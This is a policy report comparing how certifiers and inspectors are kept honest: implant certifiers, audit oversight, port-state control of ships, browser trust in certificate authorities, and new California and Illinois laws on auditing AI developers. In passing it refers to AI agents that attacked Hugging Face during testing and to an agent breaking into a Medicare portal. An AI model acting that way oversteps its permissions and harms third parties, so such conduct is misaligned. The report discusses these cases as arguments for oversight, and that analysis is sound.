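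The 371 women will receive between €6,000 and €47,000 each, so TÜV owes them at most €17.4 million. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* quotes their lawyer, Olivier Aumaître, who expects more such rulings over the next two years. In 2021 he represented 20,000 women, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. If all of them won awards in this range, TÜV would owe between €120 million and €940 million. That would give other certifiers a reason to be careful, but the first final awards came almost 16 years after the scandal broke.

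### New European rules and a shortage of certifiers

Mezher (2017) reports in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case heavily influenced the revision of EU device law. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. A company could no longer count on hiding its gel before every inspection, though it might still do so for several years between unannounced visits.

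The regulation also made every notified body apply for authorisation again under stricter criteria, though manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. Too few bodies qualified in time, so manufacturers had to wait for reviews of devices already on sale. In 2023 the EU therefore postponed the deadline for moving older devices to the new rules, which had been May 2024. The new deadline is the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. Without the delay, hospitals could have lost useful products that were still waiting for review. The delay also kept devices on the market that had passed only the old, weaker checks.

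### A public body to inspect the auditors

American company auditing had the same conflict. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

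The PCAOB decides which audit firms may audit listed companies, and it can investigate and fine those firms. It inspects each firm every year or every three years, depending on how many listed clients the firm has. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so they cannot withhold money to punish strict inspections. But each company still selects and pays its own auditor, although a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of the managers. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

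Several studies suggest that the inspections improved audits. Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, looked at how auditors assess a company's internal safeguards against accounting errors. After inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's work, the firm charged more and gave more negative opinions, including to clients whose accounts did contain errors. This suggests better judgement, since a firm that only wanted to look tough could have criticised clients at random.

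Some governments do not let the PCAOB inspect the auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, which allows another comparison. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* finds better audits where the inspectors have access, but countries that refuse access may differ in other ways. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* finds that small and midsize audit firms inspected every year do better audits and charge higher fees than those inspected every three years.

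Investors seem to have noticed. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once the PCAOB began overseeing their auditors. That response measures investors' trust, which can rise even if audits don't improve. Two of the paper's three authors held posts at the PCAOB, as Leuz (2015) disclosed. None of these studies used randomly assigned inspections, so their evidence is less conclusive than the evidence from Gujarat, but they reach similar results by different methods.

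### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and a fixed fee | The firm cannot reward leniency with more business | Secret payments | About $420 more per audit in Gujarat |
| Repeat checks | A false report may come to light | The second inspector may collude | Part of the work has to be done twice |
| A public body that inspects auditors | Careless auditors risk fines or exclusion | The client still hires and pays | Higher audit fees and the body's own budget |
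| Liability to victims | The certifier shares the losses from its mistakes | Victims may wait many years | Lawsuits and compensation |
| Surprise visits | The firm cannot prepare for the inspector | The client still hires and pays | More inspectors, who may be scarce |

Only the first remedy takes away the firm's power to choose a lenient inspector, and it is fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the whole Gujarat package at about $1,300 per plant, including some of the pollution-control equipment the plants bought, and the benefits at $7,300. They call both figures tentative. The other remedies try instead to make leniency riskier for the inspector.

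Random assignment is harder when each client takes a long time to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a financial auditor, who must first learn a company's books, might stay for several years before another takes over. Long terms would probably suit AI testing too, because testers need time to learn how a developer's model and its safeguards work.

It also requires enough qualified inspectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, so it could have managed without a dishonest one. A state with three competent AI testers could hardly exclude one, and the testers would know it. Having few inspectors can also help, because each has a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues doubt this is enough, because American experience suggests that even an industry with very few auditors needs a regulator to keep their reports reliable.

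## Ships and website certificates: rules enforced at the point of entry

The owner of a merchant ship, like a maker of breast implants, chooses and pays the private company that certifies the product. The owner can also choose the country whose law applies on board. Ports therefore inspect foreign ships themselves and can detain or ban dangerous ones, wherever they are registered. Web browsers have a similar power over websites. Both are examples of control at the point of entry, where whoever can refuse access enforces the rules, regardless of where the system comes from. Unlike mutual acceptance of aircraft certificates, this doesn't require governments to trust each other. The hotel in Seoul, for example, could turn away an unsafe AI agent without asking anyone in Ireland or Germany.

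### Why owners can choose a lenient flag

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, its flag state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each country set its own conditions for registration, but requires a "genuine link" between ship and country and obliges the country to control the ships it accepts. No binding international rules govern the registration process, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. A 1986 treaty would have set such rules, but to take effect it needed 40 countries with more than a quarter of the world's tonnage, and only 15 had joined by March 2020.

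Some countries register only ships with local owners or crews. Others run open registries, which accept foreign owners and earn fees from them. An owner who finds one country's rules too strict can register the ship in another, and the first country loses the fees.

Open-registry countries usually leave inspections to classification societies, private organisations that set technical standards for ships and inspect ships against them. A society works for the shipowner, who needs its approval to get insurance and cargo, and also issues safety certificates on behalf of the flag state. This is delegated certification, as at Boeing, except that a shipowner can also switch certifiers.

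### The sinking of the Erika

The tanker Erika, built in Japan in 1975, had sailed under three open-registry flags and eight names, and had had four classification societies and four managers. Her last flag was Maltese. A Maltese company owned her, two Liberian companies controlled that company, and French investigators could not establish with certainty who was behind them. These details come from the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, France's permanent commission of enquiry into accidents at sea.

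In February 1998 a surveyor from RINA, an Italian classification society, found that parts of the Erika's main deck had lost between 18% and 68% of their thickness. RINA would not accept the ship without major repairs. A shipyard in Montenegro did the repairs that summer, and RINA gave the ship its highest class. In November 1999 its surveyor again found thinning steel in the ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep a ship stable. He did not measure it, but asked for measurements before January 2000 and let the ship keep sailing.

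The tanker broke in two off Brittany on 12 December, 18 days after that survey ended, carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy oil. The French navy rescued the whole crew. About 19,800 tonnes of oil spilled and polluted several hundred kilometres of coast, according to the IOPC Funds (2015), the international bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills. According to ITIC, an insurer, experts appointed by the French courts concluded that serious corrosion in two ballast tanks had made the collapse inevitable.

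Port officials inspected the Erika eight times from April 1996, and oil companies that might hire her sent inspectors seven times in about her last year. None of them examined her internal structure, largely because she was loading or unloading. The oil companies' reports repeated what her captains had said about the tanks. In May 1998 Norwegian officials recorded corrosion of the hull and asked other ports to give her priority for inspection. A year later officials in Sardinia checked only her certificates but called this an extended inspection, which cancelled the priority.

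Most of the seven other ships built to the same design also had structural problems. The classification societies responsible for them did not exchange information, so each could treat a shared weakness as one ship's problem. A fault in one of the few models behind most AI agents could go unnoticed in the same way if each builder kept its test results to itself.

Insurers and the IOPC Funds paid €129.7 million in compensation. Separately, French criminal courts awarded €203.8 million to public bodies, environmental groups and individuals (IOPC Funds, 2019). An international treaty directs such claims at the shipowner and normally protects others, but France's highest court ruled in 2012 that RINA had acted recklessly and was also liable (IOPC Funds, 2013). As in the PIP case, it took more than a decade to settle the certifier's liability.

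### How ports select, detain and ban ships

Port inspection in Europe and Canada follows the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement between the maritime authorities of 28 countries. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. The members share THETIS, a database of ship details and earlier inspection reports. It also assigns each ship a risk profile based on its type, age, record, flag, classification society and the company that runs it. According to BIMCO's *The Inspection Regime on Paris MoU* (2018), a ship with five or more points counts as high risk.

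High-risk ships are due for inspection six months after their last one, standard ships after 12 months and low-risk ships after 36. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025) sets out Britain's version of the rules. An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and general condition, then looks more closely if something seems wrong. High-risk ships get a longer inspection and must stay in port until it is finished. The same applies to tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships over 12 years old.

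If the inspector finds a clear hazard, the ship must stay in port until the owner fixes the problem or gets permission to sail to a repair yard. Britain charges the owner for an inspection that ends in detention, but the owner can't choose the inspector and so can't reward a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat could.

Repeated detentions lead to a ban from every port in the region. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least 12. A third lasts at least 24 months, and the owner can have it lifted only if the ship has a white-listed flag, recognised certificates and a manager with a good record. Another detention after that bans the ship permanently. Changing the flag or selling the ship does not end a ban. Ports can enforce this rule because a ship keeps the same IMO identification number when its name changes. AI agents would need a similarly durable identity for such bans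 to work.

### How the Paris Memorandum ranks flags

Each year the members publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on three years of inspections. A flag is blacklisted if its detentions exceed a limit that depends on N, its number of inspections. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives the formula:

limit = 0.07 × N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

The 0.07 is the 7% detention rate that the members tolerate. The last term is a margin for chance, so that a few unlucky inspections do not put a small registry on the black list. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, against a limit of 9.66 + 0.5 + 4.93, or about 15. Replacing the two plus signs with minus signs gives the limit for the white list, and flags between the two limits are grey.

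| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The figures come from the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). Panama and Sierra Leone have almost the same rate, but Panama has had enough inspections to rule out chance. An open registry can also do well. Malta, the *Erika*'s flag state, is now comfortably on the white list, and RINA is in the top category for classification societies.

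The ranking gives owners a reason to avoid the worst flags, since a bad flag raises a ship's risk profile and brings more inspections, which take time. It also gives registries a reason to turn away bad ships. But the 7% threshold is generous. Panama is on the white list even though its ships are detained more often than average.

### Whether port inspection makes ships safer

In 2025 inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 60% of them and detained ships 688 times. The members issued 19 bans. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024 and 2.94% in 2020. The Paris MoU found no particular kind of fault behind the rise and sees it as a possible sign of falling standards. The rise might also reflect better targeting. Inspectors look for the riskiest ships, so the detention rate is a poor measure of how safe shipping is.

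The Tokyo MoU, a similar agreement for Asia and the Pacific, goes further and says that falling accident rates, and their strong correlation with detentions, have "proved" its role in removing substandard ships (summary published as World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). But the Tokyo MoU is judging its own work, and a correlation can't prove that role because ships and navigation equipment also improved over the years.

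Independent research is somewhat more convincing. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied Swedish inspections in 2008 and found that ships tended to have fewer faults at their next inspection. The economist Sabine Knapp and her colleagues have linked inspections to a lower risk of serious accidents. Neither result comes from an experiment, and an owner may repair only what inspectors can see. Inspection probably does make ships safer on average, but the Erika could have passed many more inspections of the same kind and still sunk.

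### Tankers with false flags

Port inspectors can't check ships that stay out of their ports. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Many belong to the shadow fleet, which consists mostly of old tankers that have obscure owners and carry sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and elsewhere. A shipbroker estimated in August 2025 that the fleet had 1,140 oil tankers, more than 18% of the world's total (cited in Atlantic Council, *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever*, 2026).

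Some of these ships fly a false flag, claiming a registration that the country never granted or has ended. Criminals set up convincing websites for registries that do not exist, sometimes in the name of landlocked countries. The IMO's count of falsely flagged ships rose from 470 at the end of 2025 (The Maritime Executive, *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*, 2026) to 529 in April and 587 in the latest count (Schuler, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, 2026). Of the 529 ships, 356 had no classification society (Marine Insight, *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*), so neither a flag state nor a private certifier was checking their hulls.

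European navies have begun to enforce the rules at sea. The Law of the Sea Convention lets a warship board a vessel if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it has no nationality, and a false flag counts. On 1 December 2026 an EU force boarded the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea and confirmed she was stateless. Such boardings seem to have affected Russia's trade. The number of its falsely flagged shadow ships fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June, according to a think tank's count in Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026). The IMO's total kept rising because it covers other trades too. Windward, which sells ship-tracking data, estimates that 62% of the roughly 430 tankers in the Iranian trade fly false flags.

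However, 107 shadow ships have moved to the Russian flag since January 2025. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) describes one of them, the tanker Phoenix, also known as Boracay, which had falsely flown the flag of Benin and which French commandos boarded. A genuine Russian registration removes the legal ground for boarding the ship as stateless, but it does not make the hull any sounder. The ship can keep trading as long as some ports accept it, so refusal by European ports alone cannot force it to meet their standards.

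### How a website gets its certificate

A browser has a harder gate to avoid, because nearly everyone who visits a website uses one. Before the consultant in Dublin, or her AI agent, sends card details to the hotel in Seoul, the browser has to make sure that the website really belongs to the hotel's address. It relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a web address:

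1. The hotel creates two mathematically linked keys. It publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. It sends the public key and its web address to a certificate authority.
3. The authority asks for proof that the hotel controls the address, for example by having it place a code on the site.
4. The authority issues a certificate that ties the address to the public key, and signs it digitally.
5. When a visitor connects, the browser checks that the signature leads back to an authority it trusts, and that the site holds the matching secret key.

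The connection is then encrypted, so an impostor without the secret key can't read it. The certificate is not evidence that the hotel is honest or its rooms are clean.

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, each keep a list of trusted authorities. An authority that wants to join must publish its procedures and pass a yearly audit at its own expense. Browser makers and authorities agree on minimum rules in an industry association, the CA/Browser Forum, but each browser maker decides for itself whom to trust. Because any trusted authority can generally issue a certificate for any address, a careless authority in one country endangers websites everywhere, including those that have never done business with it.

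### The DigiNotar break-in

In June 2011 an intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. On 10 July the intruder created a certificate that worked for every google.com address. Fox-IT, a security company that DigiNotar hired to investigate, counted 531 false certificates. DigiNotar had passed its audits, but Fox-IT found that its certificate-issuing servers had no antivirus software and all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

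DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it found. It missed the one for Google and did not tell browser makers or the public. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic between Iranians and Google. Fox-IT traced the certificate to about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

The attack became public in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Most other websites had no such protection. As with the Medicare breach, DigiNotar had known about the attack for weeks without disclosing it.

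Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates used by the Dutch government, which had vouched for them, but blocked them when the government withdrew its assurance. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request, to give public services time to replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September, which left little money for anyone seeking compensation.

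### Public certificate logs

Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each certificate to the logs, usually before it issues the final version. A log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, typically within 24 hours. Chrome requires these timestamps for all certificates issued after April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule later that year, and desktop Firefox followed in 2025. The hotel in Seoul can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

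The operator of a log can't secretly delete an entry. The software turns every certificate into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the certificate. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash represents the whole log. Deleting or altering an old entry would change that final hash, which outsiders have recorded. Each step halves the number of hashes, so proving that one certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 hashes (2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion).

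The logs don't prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if somebody monitors them. Even so, with logs in place, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to either publish the false Google certificate in a log, where Google could have found it within about a day, or use one that browsers rejected.

### The removal of Symantec and Entrust

In 2015 Google found an unrequested certificate for google.com in the logs. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it as a test. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. After Google pointed to more, Symantec found another 164 for real addresses and 2,458 for addresses nobody had registered.

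In January 2017, a researcher found more suspicious certificates in the logs, which were traced to partner companies that checked applicants on Symantec's behalf. Google said Symantec had supervised these partners so poorly that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 were improper. Both figures could be defended, since Google was counting certificates that nobody could vouch for and Symantec was counting known errors. Browser makers have good reason to care about the larger number, because their browsers rely on the checks and cannot repeat them.

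Google could not drop Symantec from Chrome overnight, the way it had dropped DigiNotar. By Google's estimate, Symantec had accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015, so millions of people would have seen warnings on ordinary websites. Google announced its plan in March 2017 and withdrew trust in stages until October 2018. In the meantime, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

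Browser makers penalized Entrust, a smaller authority, without any known attack. Entrust had repeatedly broken the industry's rules and been slow to correct its mistakes. In one case in 2024, it left more than 26,000 certificates with a formal error in use past the cancellation deadline because replacing them would have inconvenienced customers. Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that autumn, and Apple and Mozilla made similar decisions. Older certificates worked until they expired, so websites had time to switch. This gentler penalty was possible because the log timestamps prevented Entrust from passing off new certificates as old ones.

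### Power without a public mandate

No parliament gave browser makers this power. Chrome has around two-thirds of the browser market, so exclusion from its list alone can end a certificate authority's business. Google also runs its own certificate authority, which gives it a commercial interest in what happens to the others. A shipowner in Britain can appeal against a detention and claim compensation if it was unjustified, but a certificate authority that a browser drops has no comparable right under the browser's rules.

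The CA/Browser Forum is only a partial check on browser makers. In 2019 its certificate authorities voted down a proposal to shorten the maximum life of a certificate from about two years to about one. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject the longer certificates, and the industry had to comply. The change improved security, because stolen or mistakenly issued certificates now expire sooner, but Apple could override another vote for a worse reason.

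In the browser makers' defence, Mozilla discusses whether to remove a certificate authority on a public forum where the authority can reply, and anyone could see much of the evidence against Symantec and Entrust. Browser makers also have a reason to be cautious, since users who can't reach their bank may switch browsers. State supervision did not protect users from DigiNotar, even though the Dutch telecommunications regulator supervised part of its business.

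### The dispute over Article 45

The EU tried to limit this power when it revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identity. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise a type of certificate that names the company or person behind a website. Only providers supervised by an EU state may issue it. The main browsers had stopped displaying company names prominently, and the European Commission argued that consumers should be able to see whom they are dealing with. It also did not want American companies to make the final decision on whether a European certificate was acceptable.

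Mozilla, digital rights groups and several hundred security researchers objected in 2023. They feared that any EU government could put an authority on every browser's list, and that browsers could not remove it quickly if it was hacked or helped the government spy on people. The article also forbids mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation, which might have ruled out the logs. The fear of spying had a precedent in Kazakhstan, which in 2019 told citizens to install a government certificate that let it read their encrypted traffic. Browser makers blocked the certificate.

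The final regulation, in force since 20 May 2024, kept the duty to recognise these certificates. A browser maker with substantiated security concerns about a certificate may take precautions against it, but must report them to the authorities. A national supervisor then investigates and, if it finds no reason to withdraw the certificate, asks the browser maker to end the precautions. The preamble says that browser makers remain free to decide how to secure and encrypt connections.

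European technical standards offer a way to reconcile the two sides by letting a website use an ordinary certificate for encryption and a separate, state-supervised one to show who owns it. A rogue authority could then display a false name but couldn't intercept traffic by itself. This division is sensible because governments are well placed to confirm a company's legal identity and browser makers know more about attacks on encryption. It remains unclear who would prevail if a browser maker and a supervisor disagreed about a particular authority.

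### What this would require for AI agents

Enforcing rules at the point of entry does little if there is a convenient way around it. The Phoenix can sell oil without visiting Rotterdam, but a website without a valid certificate loses most of its visitors. AI agents are currently closer to the Phoenix, because many can use a website through an ordinary browser with a person's own password.

The gatekeepers also need shared records. A port in Spain can see what inspectors found in Poland, and anyone can read the certificate logs. But a shop that expelled a dangerous agent would have no routine way to warn the next shop. The records would have to be accurate, because the cursory inspection in Sardinia made the Erika look safer to every other port.

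Finally, the threat of refusal has to be credible. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar in days but took 19 months to drop Symantec, because so many websites depended on it. Platforms would have the same problem with AI agents, almost all of which run on three families of models. They could easily refuse one small builder's agent, but refusing every agent that runs on GPT would turn away so many customers that few shops could afford it, even after a serious failure. Narrower penalties like the one for Entrust, such as blocking new versions or withdrawing only the permission to pay, would be more credible.

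## California and Illinois: outside auditors for AI developers

Shops and browsers can refuse an AI agent only once it reaches them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and nobody outside OpenAI could have inspected them without its permission. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on outside auditors, who would examine AI developers' internal work. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California regulates who may audit developers but does not require developers to be audited.

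### Regulatory markets

The idea behind California's law comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They call it a regulatory market. The government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to make sure they do. Each company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. For the travel agent from Berlin, a state might cap the rate at which an agent sends personal data to the wrong person. One regulator might test the agent on thousands of invented bookings, while another might monitor its real ones.

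Private regulators can pay technical staff salaries that governments struggle to match, and they can change a test without waiting for a new law. Because they compete for customers, they also have a reason to find cheap ways of meeting the state's targets.

The danger is that auditors will compete for clients by being lenient. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits with bond ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

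Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the private regulators and be able to withdraw their licences if they fail to secure the outcomes. This could work for misdirected passport scans, which may happen often enough to count. It would work less well for a disaster that happens once in twenty years, because a lenient regulator could have a perfect record until the disaster happened.

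### How SB 813 lost its standards

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a proposal for something close to a regulatory market. The attorney general would designate private certifiers for three years at a time. Each certifier would write its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, subject to minimum requirements, and withdraw its certificate from models that fell short. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official digests of these early versions.

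Under the March version, a developer sued for an injury could defend itself by showing that its model had a certificate when the injury occurred. In May McNerney weakened this defense to a presumption of reasonable care, so the victim could still win by proving that the developer had been careless. Either rule would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

The bill stalled in committee that month. In January 2026 McNerney dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to designate the private assessors, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). By the summer, the commission was also supposed to write standards for compliance with state law and stricter ones for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in health care, finance, transport and cybersecurity,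 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

On 24 August McNerney removed both the commission and the state standards. Six days later the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

| Version | Who sets the standards | Who designates the assessors | What approval is worth in court |
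|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Each certifier, within state limits | Attorney general | A defence against liability |
| May 2025 | Each certifier, within state limits | Attorney general | A presumption of reasonable care |
| June 2026 | A state commission | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | No special protection |
| Enacted law | No state standards, though working groups help identify existing ones | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

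### What the enacted laws require

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedure for losing that status. Under the enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO must report every year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but may black out trade secrets.

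An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but developers can still switch to a more lenient auditor, as the plants in Gujarat could.

A second law, AB 1405, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers AI auditors in general. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, auditors must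 also keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work.

Newsom then decided that these deadlines were too late. His Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027. It also brought forward the deadline for the registry, although Mondaq's summary gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new date. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

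Neither law requires any company to have an audit, and SB 813 states this explicitly. The Berlin firm could sell its travel agent in California without one. If it bought a covered audit, it might learn little about how the agent behaves, since an auditor can check a company's internal controls without testing its product. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether the AI system itself is safe and reliable enough to comply with the law.

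California has thus enacted a regulatory market without its two main parts. The state doesn't require companies to buy the services of a private regulator, and it doesn't set any outcome that the regulator must achieve.

### What an audit is worth in court

When someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose the former customer whose passport scan went to Seoul sued the California laboratory. The laboratory could present a clean audit as evidence that it had been careful. The customer could reply that the auditor never looked at how the model searches a mailbox. A critical audit might help him if it proved the laboratory had known about the weakness.

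The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and HubSpot, warned that this rule would push companies into buying audits as a legal defence. It wanted the law to guarantee that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence. It also complained that it was unclear which standards count as "identified" and who decides.

The prediction already looks right, since Mondaq's summary advises developers to make a deliberate, documented decision about voluntary audits and suggests that investors ask about a company's audits before investing. Whether this pressure is a problem depends on whether the audits are thorough enough that they could find faults before customers do, or so superficial that they would mainly help developers defend themselves legally.

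### Whether California acted too early

More broadly, the Business Software Alliance argues that California should have decided which uses of AI need an outside check before regulating the people who do the checking. The law sets no minimum experience for IVOs and doesn't require independent validation of their methods, so customers might trust the state's title more than it deserves. The association would rather rely on international standards and on impact assessments, in which companies identify the risks of their own systems.

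International standards are a sensible basis for auditing agents that work across borders, and SB 813 tells the agency to consider them. Impact assessments are weaker than audits because the company writes them itself. Bauer-Kahan argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

Supporters can also reply that waiting for the auditing industry to mature could take a long time, because auditors will have few customers until someone requires or rewards audits. California legislators had tried to require AI audits in several earlier bills, but none of these requirements had become law by July 2026. The Assembly committee's analysis suggests that they failed because nobody had settled who was qualified to audit and by what standards. Business groups themselves called the auditing industry "virtually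 non-existent" in an earlier letter opposing AB 1405.

Removing the state standards weakens this defence. The Chamber of Commerce, one of the groups behind that letter, had demanded clear standards for auditors, then objected to the commission that would have written them. The agency can now check an auditor's qualifications but has no duty to define what a safe model is.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

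Illinois's law, SB 315, requires AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a step that California avoided. The law applies to developers that build large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must also publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

The California Assembly committee describes the audit rules in the version that the Illinois legislature passed. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job. The audit report must cover:

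- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them
- the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest

The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, which makes audits compulsory, although OpenAI's trade association fought voluntary audits in California. One likely reason for the difference is that SB 315 affects only a handful of very large developers, whereas California's rules could eventually affect every company in the association.

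The Illinois audit also has weaknesses. The developer writes the framework, so a company can pass by making modest promises and keeping them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Annual audits can also be too infrequent. OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs less than seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor could have completed that year's audit without seeing any of them.

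SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but such standards barely exist for AI. California's IVO scheme could help because a developer could choose a California-approved IVO for its Illinois audit, though neither state requires this.

### Reporting incidents

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, already requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't comply, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

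SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting an incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The law focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and probably fell below the bar for reporting.

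Victims also might not learn anything from these reports, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. If an agent broke into another Medicare portal, the developer could report it to California on time without Australian officials finding out. To protect victims, a reporting law would also have to require the developer or the state to notify them.

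### The November plan

On 16 November 2026 the Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that Newsom had requested in his executive order. The agency worked with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. One of the experts was Hadfield, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The plan would restore both missing parts of her regulatory market.

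The state would set binding minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn these into tests, assess each large developer continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains that developers would have to prove that they comply. If they couldn't, a court could bar them from developing further models until they proved it. A failed audit, which a developer can ignore under SB 813, could then stop its work, and that would bring California closer to the way aircraft and reactors are licensed.

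Unlike a regulatory market, the plan asks the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, but auditors would have less reason to compete on price and quality, so the state would have to control both.

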